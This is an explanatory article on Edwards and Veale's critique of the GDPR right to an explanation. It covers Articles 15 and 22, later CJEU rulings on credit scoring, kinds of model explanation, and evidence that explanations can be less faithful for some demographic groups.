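# Edwards and Veale's critique of the GDPR right to an explanation

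## The two papers and the law they examine

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. It binds every controller, an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and gives rights to data subjects, the people the data are about. Some of these rights concern decisions that computers make about people, such as whether to grant a loan or whom to invite to a job interview. Lawyers and computer scientists have disagreed since 2016 over whether the GDPR includes a right to an explanation, which would let people learn how an automated decision about them was made.

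In 2017 Lilian Edwards was professor of Internet law at the University of Strathclyde, and Michael Veale was a doctoral candidate at University College London who studied the use of machine learning in the public sector. Their article *Slave to the Algorithm* appeared that year in the *Duke Law & Technology Review*. They posted a shorter sequel, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, online in October 2017 and published it in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2018. They argued that the GDPR's provisions on explanation are so narrow and unclear that they would often have been little use in the best-known cases of algorithmic harm, and that the explanations computer scientists can produce may not be the kind the law refers to. They feared a "transparency fallacy", the illusion of a remedy created by a right to information that people cannot use. They preferred other parts of the GDPR, such as impact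 assessments and certification, which might lead to better systems in the first place.

Both papers are mainly about machine learning. In older, rule-based software, a programmer writes the steps that lead from the details of a card payment to a fraud warning, and another person can read them. A machine-learning system gets its rule from examples instead. Developers collect records of past cases, such as facts about each borrower and whether that borrower repaid. A learning algorithm then adjusts a model until its predictions fit the known outcomes well, and the developers test it on records they held back. The finished model takes the facts of a new case and returns a prediction. Developers usually judge the model by its accuracy rather than by how readable its inner structure is. It may combine hundreds of inputs, with the effect of each depending on the others, so even someone with full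 access to it may be unable to identify a single step as the reason for a result.

### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 deals with decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. Its first paragraph gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Paragraph 2 lifts this restriction where the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, where EU or national law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. If the controller relies on a contract or on consent, paragraph 3 requires it to take suitable protective measures, including at least a right to have a human intervene, to put one's point of view and to contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not list a right to an explanation. If the controller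 relies on a law, that law must contain safeguards. Paragraph 4 strictly limits the use of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion.

Article 15 gives people a general right to ask a controller whether it is processing data about them and to receive a copy of that data. Under Article 15(1)(h), the controller must also disclose whether it makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22 and, "at least in those cases, meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the person. The controller must normally respond within a month, free of charge. Articles 13 and 14 contain the same phrase about logic, but they cover what a controller must tell people without being asked, around the time it obtains their data.

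The GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision only in recital 71. Recitals are the numbered passages in the preamble of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. Recital 71 gives two examples of automated decisions, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. It repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds "specific information to the data subject" and a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". As of July 2026, the EU had not changed any of this wording.

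Much of the law they examine is older than the GDPR. The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive already included a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, in its Article 15, and a right to "knowledge of the logic involved", in its Article 12. While drafting the directive in 1992, the European Commission had warned that human decision-makers might trust a computer's apparently objective output too much and give up their own responsibility. Few people used either provision. Edwards and Veale report that courts scarcely ever dealt with them and that member states disagreed about what Article 15 meant, with some treating it as a ban on such decisions and others as a right to challenge them.

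### The dispute over whether the right exists

A short workshop paper did much to spread the idea that the GDPR had created something larger. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) told machine-learning researchers that the new law would "effectively create" such a right. They granted that on the surface the law only repeated the directive. But a directive works through national laws, whereas a regulation applies directly in every member state, and regulators would now be able to fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

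Goodman and Flaxman argued briefly that Article 22 requires safeguards without listing them all, and that Articles 13 and 14 require meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. They then discussed what explaining a model would involve. They thought people should at least be able to find out how the inputs relate to the predictions, such as which inputs matter most and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority. This is easy for a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, and perhaps hardest for a neural network with many layers.

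Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that the legal argument conflated different kinds of explanation. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one specific decision, and they asked when each could be given. For example, before a lender gives anyone a credit score, it can describe the kinds of data it uses, what the score is for and how the score may affect the interest rate. It can normally tell a particular customer how much weight her own data had only after it has scored her. Newspapers and politicians were talking about a right to this later, specific explanation, which Wachter and colleagues could not find in any binding provision.

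Article 22(3) does not mention a right to an explanation. The right appears in a recital, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital can help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. The omission from the article looked deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed putting the right in the binding article, but the Council, which represents the member governments, wanted it in a recital, and the final text followed the Council. Articles 13 and 14 do not provide the right either, since they apply before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 allows requests after a decision, but they read it as covering only how the system works in general, partly because the word "envisaged" points to the future. They called what remained a "right to be informed", though they accepted that a court might one day count an explanation among the "suitable measures" in Article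 22(3).

The drafting history is good evidence about Article 22 but weaker evidence about Article 15, which has its own wording and purpose. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) based their reply to both papers on Articles 13 to 15. They conceded that no single provision is labelled a "right to explanation", but argued that the right is not illusory.

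Edwards and Veale took a position between the two camps. They agreed that recital 71 gave the right "shaky foundations", but pointed out that the drafters had moved many disputed matters into the recitals for political reasons, which makes it harder to dismiss a recital as commentary. They saw more promise in Article 15 because access comes after processing, so a controller could in principle account for a specific decision. The Court of Justice has since ruled on that question. Their main concern was whether such rights were "the remedies one would really start from given a free hand", rather than whether the right existed. The answer depends on what an explanation can contain.

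### Kinds of explanation

A model-centric explanation, in Edwards and Veale's terms, describes a model as a whole and is the same for everybody. It can cover the model's purpose and type, its training data, its accuracy overall and for particular groups, the tests its developers ran for unwanted behaviour, and a simplified account of how inputs lead to outputs. A subject-centric explanation starts from one person's record and describes how the model treats that record and similar ones. Edwards and Veale list four types of subject-centric explanation, based on sensitivity, similar cases, demographics and performance.

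An invented lender can illustrate them. Its model uses only yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of euros, and the lender automatically approves a loan if

2 × income − 3 × debt ≥ 30.

An applicant with an income of 30 thousand and debts of 12 thousand scores 60 − 36 = 24, which is 6 points short, so the lender refuses her. Each extra thousand of income adds 2 points and each thousand less of debt adds 3, so she would have been accepted with 3 thousand more in income or 2 thousand less in debt. The table shows what she might learn from each kind of explanation. The facts about other borrowers are fictional too.

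| Kind of explanation | Her question | What she would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric | How does the model work in general? | The lender trained it on 10,000 past loans to predict repayment. In tests it was right nine times out of ten. Income raises the score and debt lowers it, and a thousand of debt counts for more than a thousand of income. |
| Subject-centric: sensitivity | What change in my data would have changed the result? | An income of 33 instead of 30, or debts of 10 instead of 12. |
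| Subject-centric: similar cases | Which training records are most like mine? | One borrower with an income of 29 and debts of 12, and one with 31 and 13. Neither repaid. |
| Subject-centric: demographic | Who else did the model treat as it treated me? | Most of the applicants it turned down are under 30 and rent their homes. |
| Subject-centric: performance | How reliable is the model for people like me? | For past borrowers with scores in the twenties it was wrong one time in four. |

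If she wants to apply again, she needs the sensitivity explanation. If she suspects that the lender is turning away young people, the demographic explanation is more relevant, since age is not in the formula and such a pattern could arise simply because younger applicants earn less. The error rate might persuade a staff member to take a second look at her case.

Here the general logic is the entire rule, so anyone who has the formula can work out their own result. Real models are rarely this simple. With hundreds of interacting inputs, a general account that a person can follow has to leave things out; if it were complete, Edwards and Veale remark, the developers could use it in place of the model. Edwards and Veale expected more from subject-centric explanations because a model may behave simply near one record even if it is very complicated overall. These explanations do not always work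 either. They sketch a model with two inputs and an irregular boundary between acceptance and refusal. One refused applicant only has to raise one input. Another is in a pocket of refusals and could be accepted by raising or lowering either input. That answer is accurate but unsatisfying, because she will still wonder why the pocket is there.

Software can produce explanations by decompositional methods, which look inside the model at its weights or decision trees, or by pedagogical methods, which only send the model queries. For the loan applicant, a pedagogical program would resubmit her record with incomes of 31, 32 and 33, and find that the refusal becomes an approval at 33, without access to the formula. Controllers who worry about trade secrets have less to fear from this method. Sceptics about the legal right also took an interest in it. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening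 the Black Box*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, developed a form of explanation close to the sensitivity type.

People can also query a model with hypothetical records, so Edwards and Veale disagreed with Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, who had held that before a decision a controller can normally explain only the general system. With access to the model, our applicant could try out different incomes and debts before she applied. Whether the GDPR obliges a lender to offer her anything like this depends on how one reads the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". On the narrow reading, the lender could give her only the information in the first row of the table. If the model were more complicated, she might then learn little more than that income helps her application and debt hurts it.

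## Which decisions the GDPR right covers

A person has to show that the GDPR entitles her to an explanation before its content matters. Edwards and Veale tested the conditions for this right on well-known cases of algorithmic harm, most of them American, and found that the people affected could rarely have met them. In December 2023, after the critique was published, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 for the first time (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). It ruled on Article 15(1)(h) in February 2025. Both cases were about credit scores, and they changed the law more for borrowers than for most of the people in Edwards and Veale's examples.

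### "Solely" automated

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. This excludes many of the systems people worry about, because organisations mostly use machine learning to advise their staff. Edwards and Veale's example was the risk scores that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that such scores were biased against black defendants. But a judge sees the score before deciding, so the system is at least nominally advisory and Article 22 would not apply. The example is hypothetical even for Europe, because policing is covered by a separate directive rather than the GDPR.

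People may approve a computer's recommendation without thinking about it. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much or too little on such advice automation bias. In 2017 the British data protection authority was asking organisations whether any human involvement meant that a decision was not "solely" automated, or only involvement that influences the outcome. European regulators chose the second reading in guidelines revised in February 2018, which say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. That year Edwards and Veale still considered the standard unclear and untested. Neither of the Court's two judgments settles how much a reviewer has to do, but the first makes the question less important in some cases.

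### What counts as a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision", and recital 71 adds only that it may include "a measure". A machine-learning model usually produces a category or an estimate, with some margin of uncertainty. Its developers could argue that the decision comes later, when a bank or a judge acts on the result. Edwards and Veale also wondered whether a model decides anything about a person when it rates them as 75% more likely than average to belong to a group whose members tend to be poor credit risks.

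The Court answered the first of these doubts in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to businesses. A lender had turned down a woman, known in the proceedings as OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its business partners made the actual decisions. The regional data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

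The Court of Justice (CJEU 2023) held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score. The scoring was plainly automated, and its effect was significant because, according to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. A score is therefore an automated decision in its own right if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it. On a narrower reading, neither company would have owed OQ an account of the score, because SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing, and the bank generally would not have had the information. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The member states had disagreed on that point since the 1995 directive.

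An advisory score can thus count as a solely automated decision if the people using it nearly always follow it. Hamburg's data protection authority saw on the day of the judgment that the ruling had wider implications. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, it compared credit agencies with AI systems that help prepare other people's decisions. It is less certain that the ruling extends to a bank that runs its own model, because the Court was worried about a gap between two companies, and such a bank has the information it would need to explain the score. A defendant relying on the same reasoning about the risk scores would need evidence that judges rarely depart from them.

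### "Legal" or "similarly significant" effects

Latanya Sweeney, a researcher at Harvard, published a study in 2013 of the adverts that Google's AdSense showed alongside searches for people's names. She searched for 2,184 names associated with a racial group on two websites. Names associated with black people, such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine, brought up far more adverts containing the word "arrest" than names associated with white people did. On one of the sites, a black-identifying name was 25% more likely to draw an advert suggesting an arrest record. Sweeney ruled out real criminal records as the explanation, but she could not tell whether Google, the advertisers or society at large was responsible.

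No person at Google had picked the adverts, so this was a rare example of full automation, but it was unclear whether the adverts had a significant enough effect for the right to apply. An advert does not change anyone's legal status, and Sweeney could have ignored it or installed an ad blocker. The legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave doubted that targeted advertising would ordinarily have significant consequences. The pattern was offensive because of how it treated black people as a group, whereas data protection law gives rights to individuals. In another of Edwards and Veale's cases, from 2004, Google placed an anti-Semitic website first in its results for the word "Jew". The person who received that ranking might not have belonged to the group it harmed.

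By 2018 European regulators had advised that advertising can sometimes have a significant effect. Edwards and Veale welcomed the possibility, because thousands of adverts are not trivial even if a single one is. They also warned that a police or airport screening system might one day inherit the same associations. The Court's judgments give little guidance on such cases. The SCHUFA ruling relied on the near-certainty that a bad score would lead to a refusal. The 2025 case arose from a phone contract worth only €10 a month, which suggests that the stakes need not be high, but nobody had asked the Court to rule on that. Sweeney would still have to show that seeing an advert had affected her about as seriously as a refusal of credit.

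### The paradox of the safeguards

The safeguards in Article 22(3) apply only where a contract or the person's consent has lifted the ban on automated decisions. If recital 71 adds an explanation to those safeguards, people would gain the right to one only when they had lost the right to avoid the decision. Edwards and Veale called this paradoxical. It seems less strange if Article 22 is read as a prohibition, because where the ban applies there should be no automated decision to explain. But if a controller breaks the ban, a person who wants to know what happened cannot rely on Article 22(3).

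Edwards and Veale saw a slightly better basis for a right to an explanation in Article 22(4), on sensitive data such as race. It requires "suitable measures" without listing any, so a court might turn to the full list in recital 71, which includes an explanation. But Sweeney would have had to show that the system chose adverts based on race. It may well have had no data on race and used many ordinary details that together revealed it, or the advertiser may have supplied particular names as triggers. She could not know which inputs the system had used without something close to the explanation she was seeking.

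The 2025 judgment avoids both problems by basing the right on Article 15(1)(h) instead. That provision covers any decision described in Article 22(1), whichever exception the controller relies on and whether or not the data are sensitive. The controller must also tell the person which of their data it used. Someone in Sweeney's position would no longer have to prove that race was an input before asking about the inputs, but the requirement of a significant effect would still be an obstacle.

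### Recitals and the timing of the explanation

The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer called CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. When she asked for the reasons, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that the agency had violated Article 15(1)(h). The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, declined to act because it thought the agency had already told her enough.

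CK sued again, and the next court appointed an expert to decide what she should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the agency should also give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

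In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data concisely and in plain language, however complex the system is. Handing over a formula or algorithm is not enough, nor is describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency therefore had to explain how its real assessment of CK could differ from the good score it had shown her.

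The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. This is the sensitivity explanation our loan applicant needed. The Court left the Austrian court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough for CK, and did not require it of every controller.

The judgment also resolves the argument over timing, which depended partly on the word "envisaged" in Article 15. Edwards and Veale had pointed out that recital 63, on the right of access, mentions the consequences of processing without that word. A description of the procedure actually applied to CK can only be given after the decision, and general information about the agency's system would not explain her result.

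The Court reasoned mainly that people cannot properly contest a decision, as Article 22(3) allows them to, if they do not understand the reasons for it. It then cited recital 71 in support. Edwards and Veale had considered the recital too weak to support a right by itself, but the Court used it only to interpret wording that was already binding.

### Trade secrets

Under Recital 63, access should not harm trade secrets or intellectual property, although this must not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". The 1995 directive had a similar defence, and Edwards and Veale thought this was probably why so few people had used the right. They found some hope in the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets, which states that it should not affect the right of access, but that statement is also in a recital.

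Edwards and Veale also proposed a technical way around the problem, using pedagogical explanations, which only query the model, instead of decompositional ones, which open it up. Opening up a model is easy for a regression, whose weights anyone can read, but difficult for deep learning, and it requires access to most of the model. A pedagogical program can send the model many slightly altered versions of one person's record and fit a much simpler model to the outputs. The simpler model may show, for instance, that debt matters more than income for records similar to this person's. An outsider with permission to query the model could produce such an explanation without further help from the company.

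Edwards and Veale thought it would be hard to reconstruct a model from explanations that each cover only cases similar to one person's. Allowing unlimited queries is riskier, and they cite research in which outsiders copied models that companies offered as online services by querying them enough times. A company could limit how much it reveals to any one person or organisation.

It is an open question whether a pedagogical explanation meets the Court's standard. The Court asked for the procedure "actually applied", but the simple model that imitates the original's answers may reach them in a different way. The Court also suggested saying what other data would have changed the result, which requires only queries to the original model. That kind of explanation seems safer for a controller than a list of weights taken from the simple model.

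The CJEU ruled that controllers do not have the final say on secrecy. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow member states to settle the matter in advance, as Austria had done by denying access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. Secrecy may still cause long delays. Over five years passed between CK's first victory in court and the CJEU's ruling.

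### Partly automated decisions

The duty in Article 15(1)(h) applies "at least" to the automated decisions covered by Article 22. Edwards and Veale inferred that it could also apply to partly automated decisions, which would include those made with many advisory systems, even ones whose output users often disagree with. This inference, one of their more hopeful arguments, remains unconfirmed.

The wording of Article 15 supports Edwards and Veale's reading, but the case law so far does not. In SCHUFA, the CJEU reasoned that if the agency's scoring were not automated decision-making, OQ could not demand this information from it. On their reading, she might have been able to. The Court made this remark while discussing a gap in protection and was not ruling on Article 15. In the Austrian case, the Court limited its answer to decisions within Article 22(1), so it did not have to say what the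 words "at least" add.

Other laws cover advisory systems more clearly. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 applies to administrative decisions taken "on the basis of" algorithmic processing. Under a decree of March 2017, the administration must tell a person who asks:

- how, and how much, the processing contributed to the decision
- which data it used and where they came from
- the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to the person's own situation
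- the operations the processing carried out

The first item makes sense only if a human may also have contributed, and the third requires an explanation of the individual case. Edwards and Veale preferred the law to the GDPR on both counts, but they warned that weights would be of little use when a layperson can't understand the inputs, and that adding explanations to an old system may not be feasible. The law also exempts areas such as defence. It does not bind private companies, so it would not have helped Sweeney or CK.

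The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more member states, has a data protection treaty called Convention 108. Edwards and Veale saw a draft of its modernised version that would have extended the right to cover all automated decisions. The text adopted in May 2018 entitles people to learn the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them, even if the decision is not solely automated. It binds both private and public bodies, but only in countries that have joined, and only once 38 countries have ratified it. In 2025 it was still short of that number.

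Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to filling the gap. It covers decisions an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, recruitment and some assessments by law enforcement of the risk of reoffending, but not ordinary advertising. A European version of the American risk scores could therefore qualify even if a human made the final decision.

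The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a proposal to postpone certain obligations for the listed systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems, so delaying those duties would not automatically delay the right. But the delay could make explanations harder to give, because organisations using these systems depend on the developers' documentation.

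### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. The new text would list the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, so lenders would find it easier to rely on the contract exception. The change would not by itself remove the right to an explanation under Article 15.

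Early in 2026, the digital rights group EDRi reported that the member governments' first compromise draft seemed to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22, which EDRi welcomed (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and negotiations with the European Parliament were to follow.

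The United Kingdom, which kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has replaced Article 22. Its Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, largely confines the old restriction to decisions based on sensitive data. Other significant decisions may be fully automated if the controller informs the person about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards no longer depend on an exception to a ban, which removes much of the paradox Edwards and Veale criticised. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". British courts do not have to follow the 2025 judgment on what an explanation must contain.

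## Why an explanation may not help the person who gets it

An explanation can put a decision right only if it is accurate enough to rely on, the person who gets it can use it, it shows what went wrong, and it leads to something the person wants. Edwards and Veale had doubts about each of these conditions. If any of them fails, the person is no better off, but the law still appears to have dealt with the problem. They called this false appearance the transparency fallacy.

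The idea comes partly from research on government. In 2006 the accounting scholar David Heald wrote of a "transparency illusion", in which disclosure may do no good and some harm, for instance by exposing private data, or by damaging trust when a government admits its failings and punishes nobody. Edwards and Veale also drew on Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society and argued that transparency leaves individuals to find information, interpret it and judge its importance, only to discover, in some cases, that they have no power to change anything. A government's disclosures at least reach journalists and opposition parties, whereas an explanation under the GDPR goes to one person.

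### Explanations that fit some people badly

Some models use inputs that mean little to people. Edwards and Veale cite LinkedIn's claim to hold over 100,000 variables on every user. Websites can record how long someone takes to click, or what they type into a box and then delete. If a model turned a woman down because of the timing of her clicks, an accurate explanation would give her nothing to correct. Decisions based on words and images are easier to explain, since a program can highlight the words in a cover letter that led to an applicant's rejection.

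An explanation may also be wrong for people with unusual records if it relies on a simple model that imitates the real one. The simple model's "fidelity" is how well it imitates the original. Suppose it gives the same answer as the real model for 95% of 10,000 loan applicants, and so is wrong about 500. If the errors fall at random, every applicant runs a 5% risk. But if 400 of the errors fall on 1,000 applicants with unusual records, the simple model is wrong about 40% of them and about 1% of the rest. Its developers can still report 95% fidelity.

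Edwards and Veale feared that when a simplified model is used to explain a complex one, its errors would fall on the people who ask for explanations. A simplified model keeps the main trend and drops the outliers, much as a line of best fit does. People with unusual records may also be more likely to get a result that seems wrong to them, and so to ask for an explanation. In 2017, Edwards and Veale knew of no research on whether this happens.

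In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later compared explanations across demographic groups. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four sets of real records, then applied four explanation methods. One was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the real model's answers around one person's record. They measured how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the overall average. The table gives their results for LIME, in percentage points.

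| What the model predicts | Records | Groups | Shortfall, logistic regression | Shortfall, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 2 sexes | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | 5 racial groups | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | 2 sexes | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | 2 racial groups | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The shortfalls are small in most rows and very large in one. The worst-served group was not always the minority. In the income data, fidelity for the neural network differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the worse-served sex was only 6.9 points below the average, so it must have made up about two-thirds of the people.

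Another method, SHAP, showed no gap when it could use every input, but gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to a few. That limit matters because an explanation has to be short for a layperson to read it. For the neural network, training LIME's simple models to give more weight to the cases they had got wrong narrowed the gaps in three of the four datasets but did not close them.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested six explanation methods on records about credit, school performance and reoffending. In one test they made small random changes to the inputs that an explanation had left out as less important. If the prediction shifted a lot, the explanation had missed something. The prediction shifted by significantly different amounts between groups in 11 of 36 comparisons. Across all measures of explanation quality, 30 of 162 comparisons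 showed a significant difference, where chance alone would produce about eight.

Language models that justify their own decisions have a similar problem. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests five such models in four regulated fields and reports systematic differences between groups, but no single pattern of harm. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), concludes that in medicine the groups most exposed to discriminatory predictions get the least reliable explanations, because the training data contain too few people from those groups. The income data show that this is not a general rule.

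So explanations can be good on average but poor for some groups, as Edwards and Veale suspected. Their more specific fear is still untested, because race and sex are only rough stand-ins for having an unusual record, and none of these studies looked at people who had asked for an explanation.

### Time, money and expertise

Even a good explanation requires work from the person who receives it. Edwards and Veale described individuals as "mostly too time-poor, resource-poor, and lacking in the necessary expertise" to use rights like the right to an explanation. They compared this right with consent to the use of personal data online. The GDPR requires consent to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. In practice, people tick a box beside a link to a privacy policy that few of them read and none can negotiate, and the company may change it later. Consent was supposed to protect people,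 but it now mostly gives companies permission to use their data. Edwards and Veale thought explanations could be worse than consent, since even an expert might learn little from one.

The comparison with consent is imperfect, because ticking a box can make a company's use of data lawful, but a useless explanation does not make an unlawful decision lawful. The person can still contest the decision. The right could do harm indirectly if legislators and companies pointed to it as proof that people have a remedy, and felt less pressure to provide one that works.

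In their 2018 article, Edwards and Veale supported this argument by pointing to how ordinary requests for access to personal data have worked in practice. They wrote that such requests take enormous time and persistence, and that mainly journalists and insiders use them effectively. People who get a bad answer often have no legal aid, and the data protection authorities that should help them lack staff and expertise.

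Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten (2018), in *Collectively exercising the right of access*, tested that right in the Netherlands, mostly under the law that preceded the GDPR. Two of the researchers and five volunteers sent 106 requests to organisations such as town councils, shops and phone companies. They answered about half within the legal limit of four weeks and about 80% eventually, after dozens of reminders. Only about a third of the replies contained the person's data. No volunteer complained to the regulator about the organisations that never answered.

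These volunteers had template letters and regular contact with the researchers, so people acting alone would probably have done worse. The letters also asked fairly simple questions: what data the organisation held, where the data came from, why it used them and who else had received them. Explaining how a model reached a decision is harder. The volunteers did not think the replies gave them much insight into how their data were used, but they learned more by comparing replies to similar requests.

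More recent figures are worse, though less representative. noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) covers 121 access requests connected with the privacy group's own legal cases since 2018. Companies answered 16.5% of them satisfactorily and 53.7% incompletely, and did not answer the rest. The sample will overrepresent bad replies because noyb brings complaints about companies, but the people making these requests also had specialist lawyers helping them. noyb also objects to a European Commission proposal to limit the right of access to "data protection purposes", which would let an employer refuse a worker who wanted records of her hours for a pay dispute.

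The claim that few people use the right is less convincing now. In *Shattering one-way mirrors*, a study of around 60 online services in 2017, Jef Ausloos and Pierre Dewitte wrote that access rights still appeared to be under-used. Some years later, in *Chronicling GDPR Transparency Rights in Practice*, they called access "a much-exercised right" and mentioned platform workers and academic researchers among its users. Many of these users act together or with help. *Harnessing the collective potential of GDPR access rights* lists around 30 cases of collective use by campaign groups, journalists and individuals.

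### Wrongs that no single letter shows

In a hypothetical case, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the lender refuses 40 from the first group and 20 from the second. It sends each of the 60 an accurate letter explaining why. One woman learns that she would have qualified with 3,000 more in income, and a man learns that he needed 2,000 less in debt. Neither can tell from the letters that the lender refused the first group at twice the rate of the second.

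To compare refusal rates between groups, the refused applicants would need to pool their letters and also know how many people from each group had applied, which only the lender knows. A higher refusal rate for one group is not always unlawful discrimination, because the groups may differ in their ability to repay. But applicants need to know that the rates differ before they can ask the lender to justify the difference.

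Edwards and Veale expected most bias to be unintended by developers and visible only across all of a system's users. Researchers struggle to find it even with the whole dataset. The political adverts that social media companies showed to selected voters in Britain posed a similar problem. Outsiders could not see other people's adverts, so volunteers installed a tool called WhoTargetsMe to record their own. The resulting count was partial and unrepresentative.

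A simplified explanation can also make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a simple model agrees with the lender's real model about everyone except 10 people in the first group, whom it would accept. It matches 190 of 200 decisions, a fidelity of 95%. But it refuses only 30 people in the first group and 20 in the second, so the difference in refusal rates falls from 20 percentage points to 10. Balagopalan and colleagues proved the general rule:

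gap in the simple model − gap in the real model = average error for group 1 − average error for group 2

The gap is the difference between the two groups' refusal rates. The simple model refuses the first group 10 percentage points less often than the real model does, and the second group equally often, so its gap is 10 points smaller. An auditor who relied on the simple model would therefore underestimate the problem, despite that model's high fidelity to the real one.

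### When people want a different decision

Mario Costeja González wanted Google to remove a search result for his name that linked to an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since repaid. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in his favour in *Google Spain*, the case that established the "right to be forgotten". Edwards and Veale point out that he apparently had no interest in why Google ranked the page so highly. People who sued Google over defamatory autocomplete suggestions also wanted action rather than an explanation. When Google's photo app labelled black people as gorillas, an explanation could help the developers avoid repeating the mistake, but it could not undo the insult.

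These examples prove only so much, because the people in them already knew what was wrong. Costeja González could see the offending link on his screen and knew that the debt was old. A woman refused a loan may not know whether the lender used the wrong income, a sensible rule or a discriminatory one. Like him, she wants a different outcome, but she may need an explanation to argue for it. Edwards and Veale accept this, and say that an explanation may help overturn a refusal of credit, bail or welfare.

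An explanation may also come too late. American courts had used reoffending scores for years before researchers exposed racial bias in them. Edwards and Veale thought people in such cases would rather the system had worked properly from the start.

### Replies to the critique

Selbst and Powles interpret the right according to its purpose. They argue that information is "meaningful" only if it is meaningful to the person who receives it, and that it should at least enable her to use her rights under the GDPR and human rights law. On this reading, a company that sends an incomprehensible explanation has broken the law, and its failure does not show that the right is empty. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. This is a good answer to the complaint that explanations will be poor, but it does less for people who lack the time or money to make a company comply.

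Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, such as "with 3 thousand more in income you would have qualified", which people could use without understanding the model. They had three aims: to help a person understand the decision, to give her grounds to contest it, and to show her what to change in future. A program looks for an altered record x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

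λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her actual record, x′ is the altered record, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output she wants. The distance d measures how much the record has changed. The program increases the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the loan applicant in the earlier example, the program would suggest cutting debt by 2 thousand rather than raising income by 3 thousand, if d treats a thousand of debt the same as a thousand of income.

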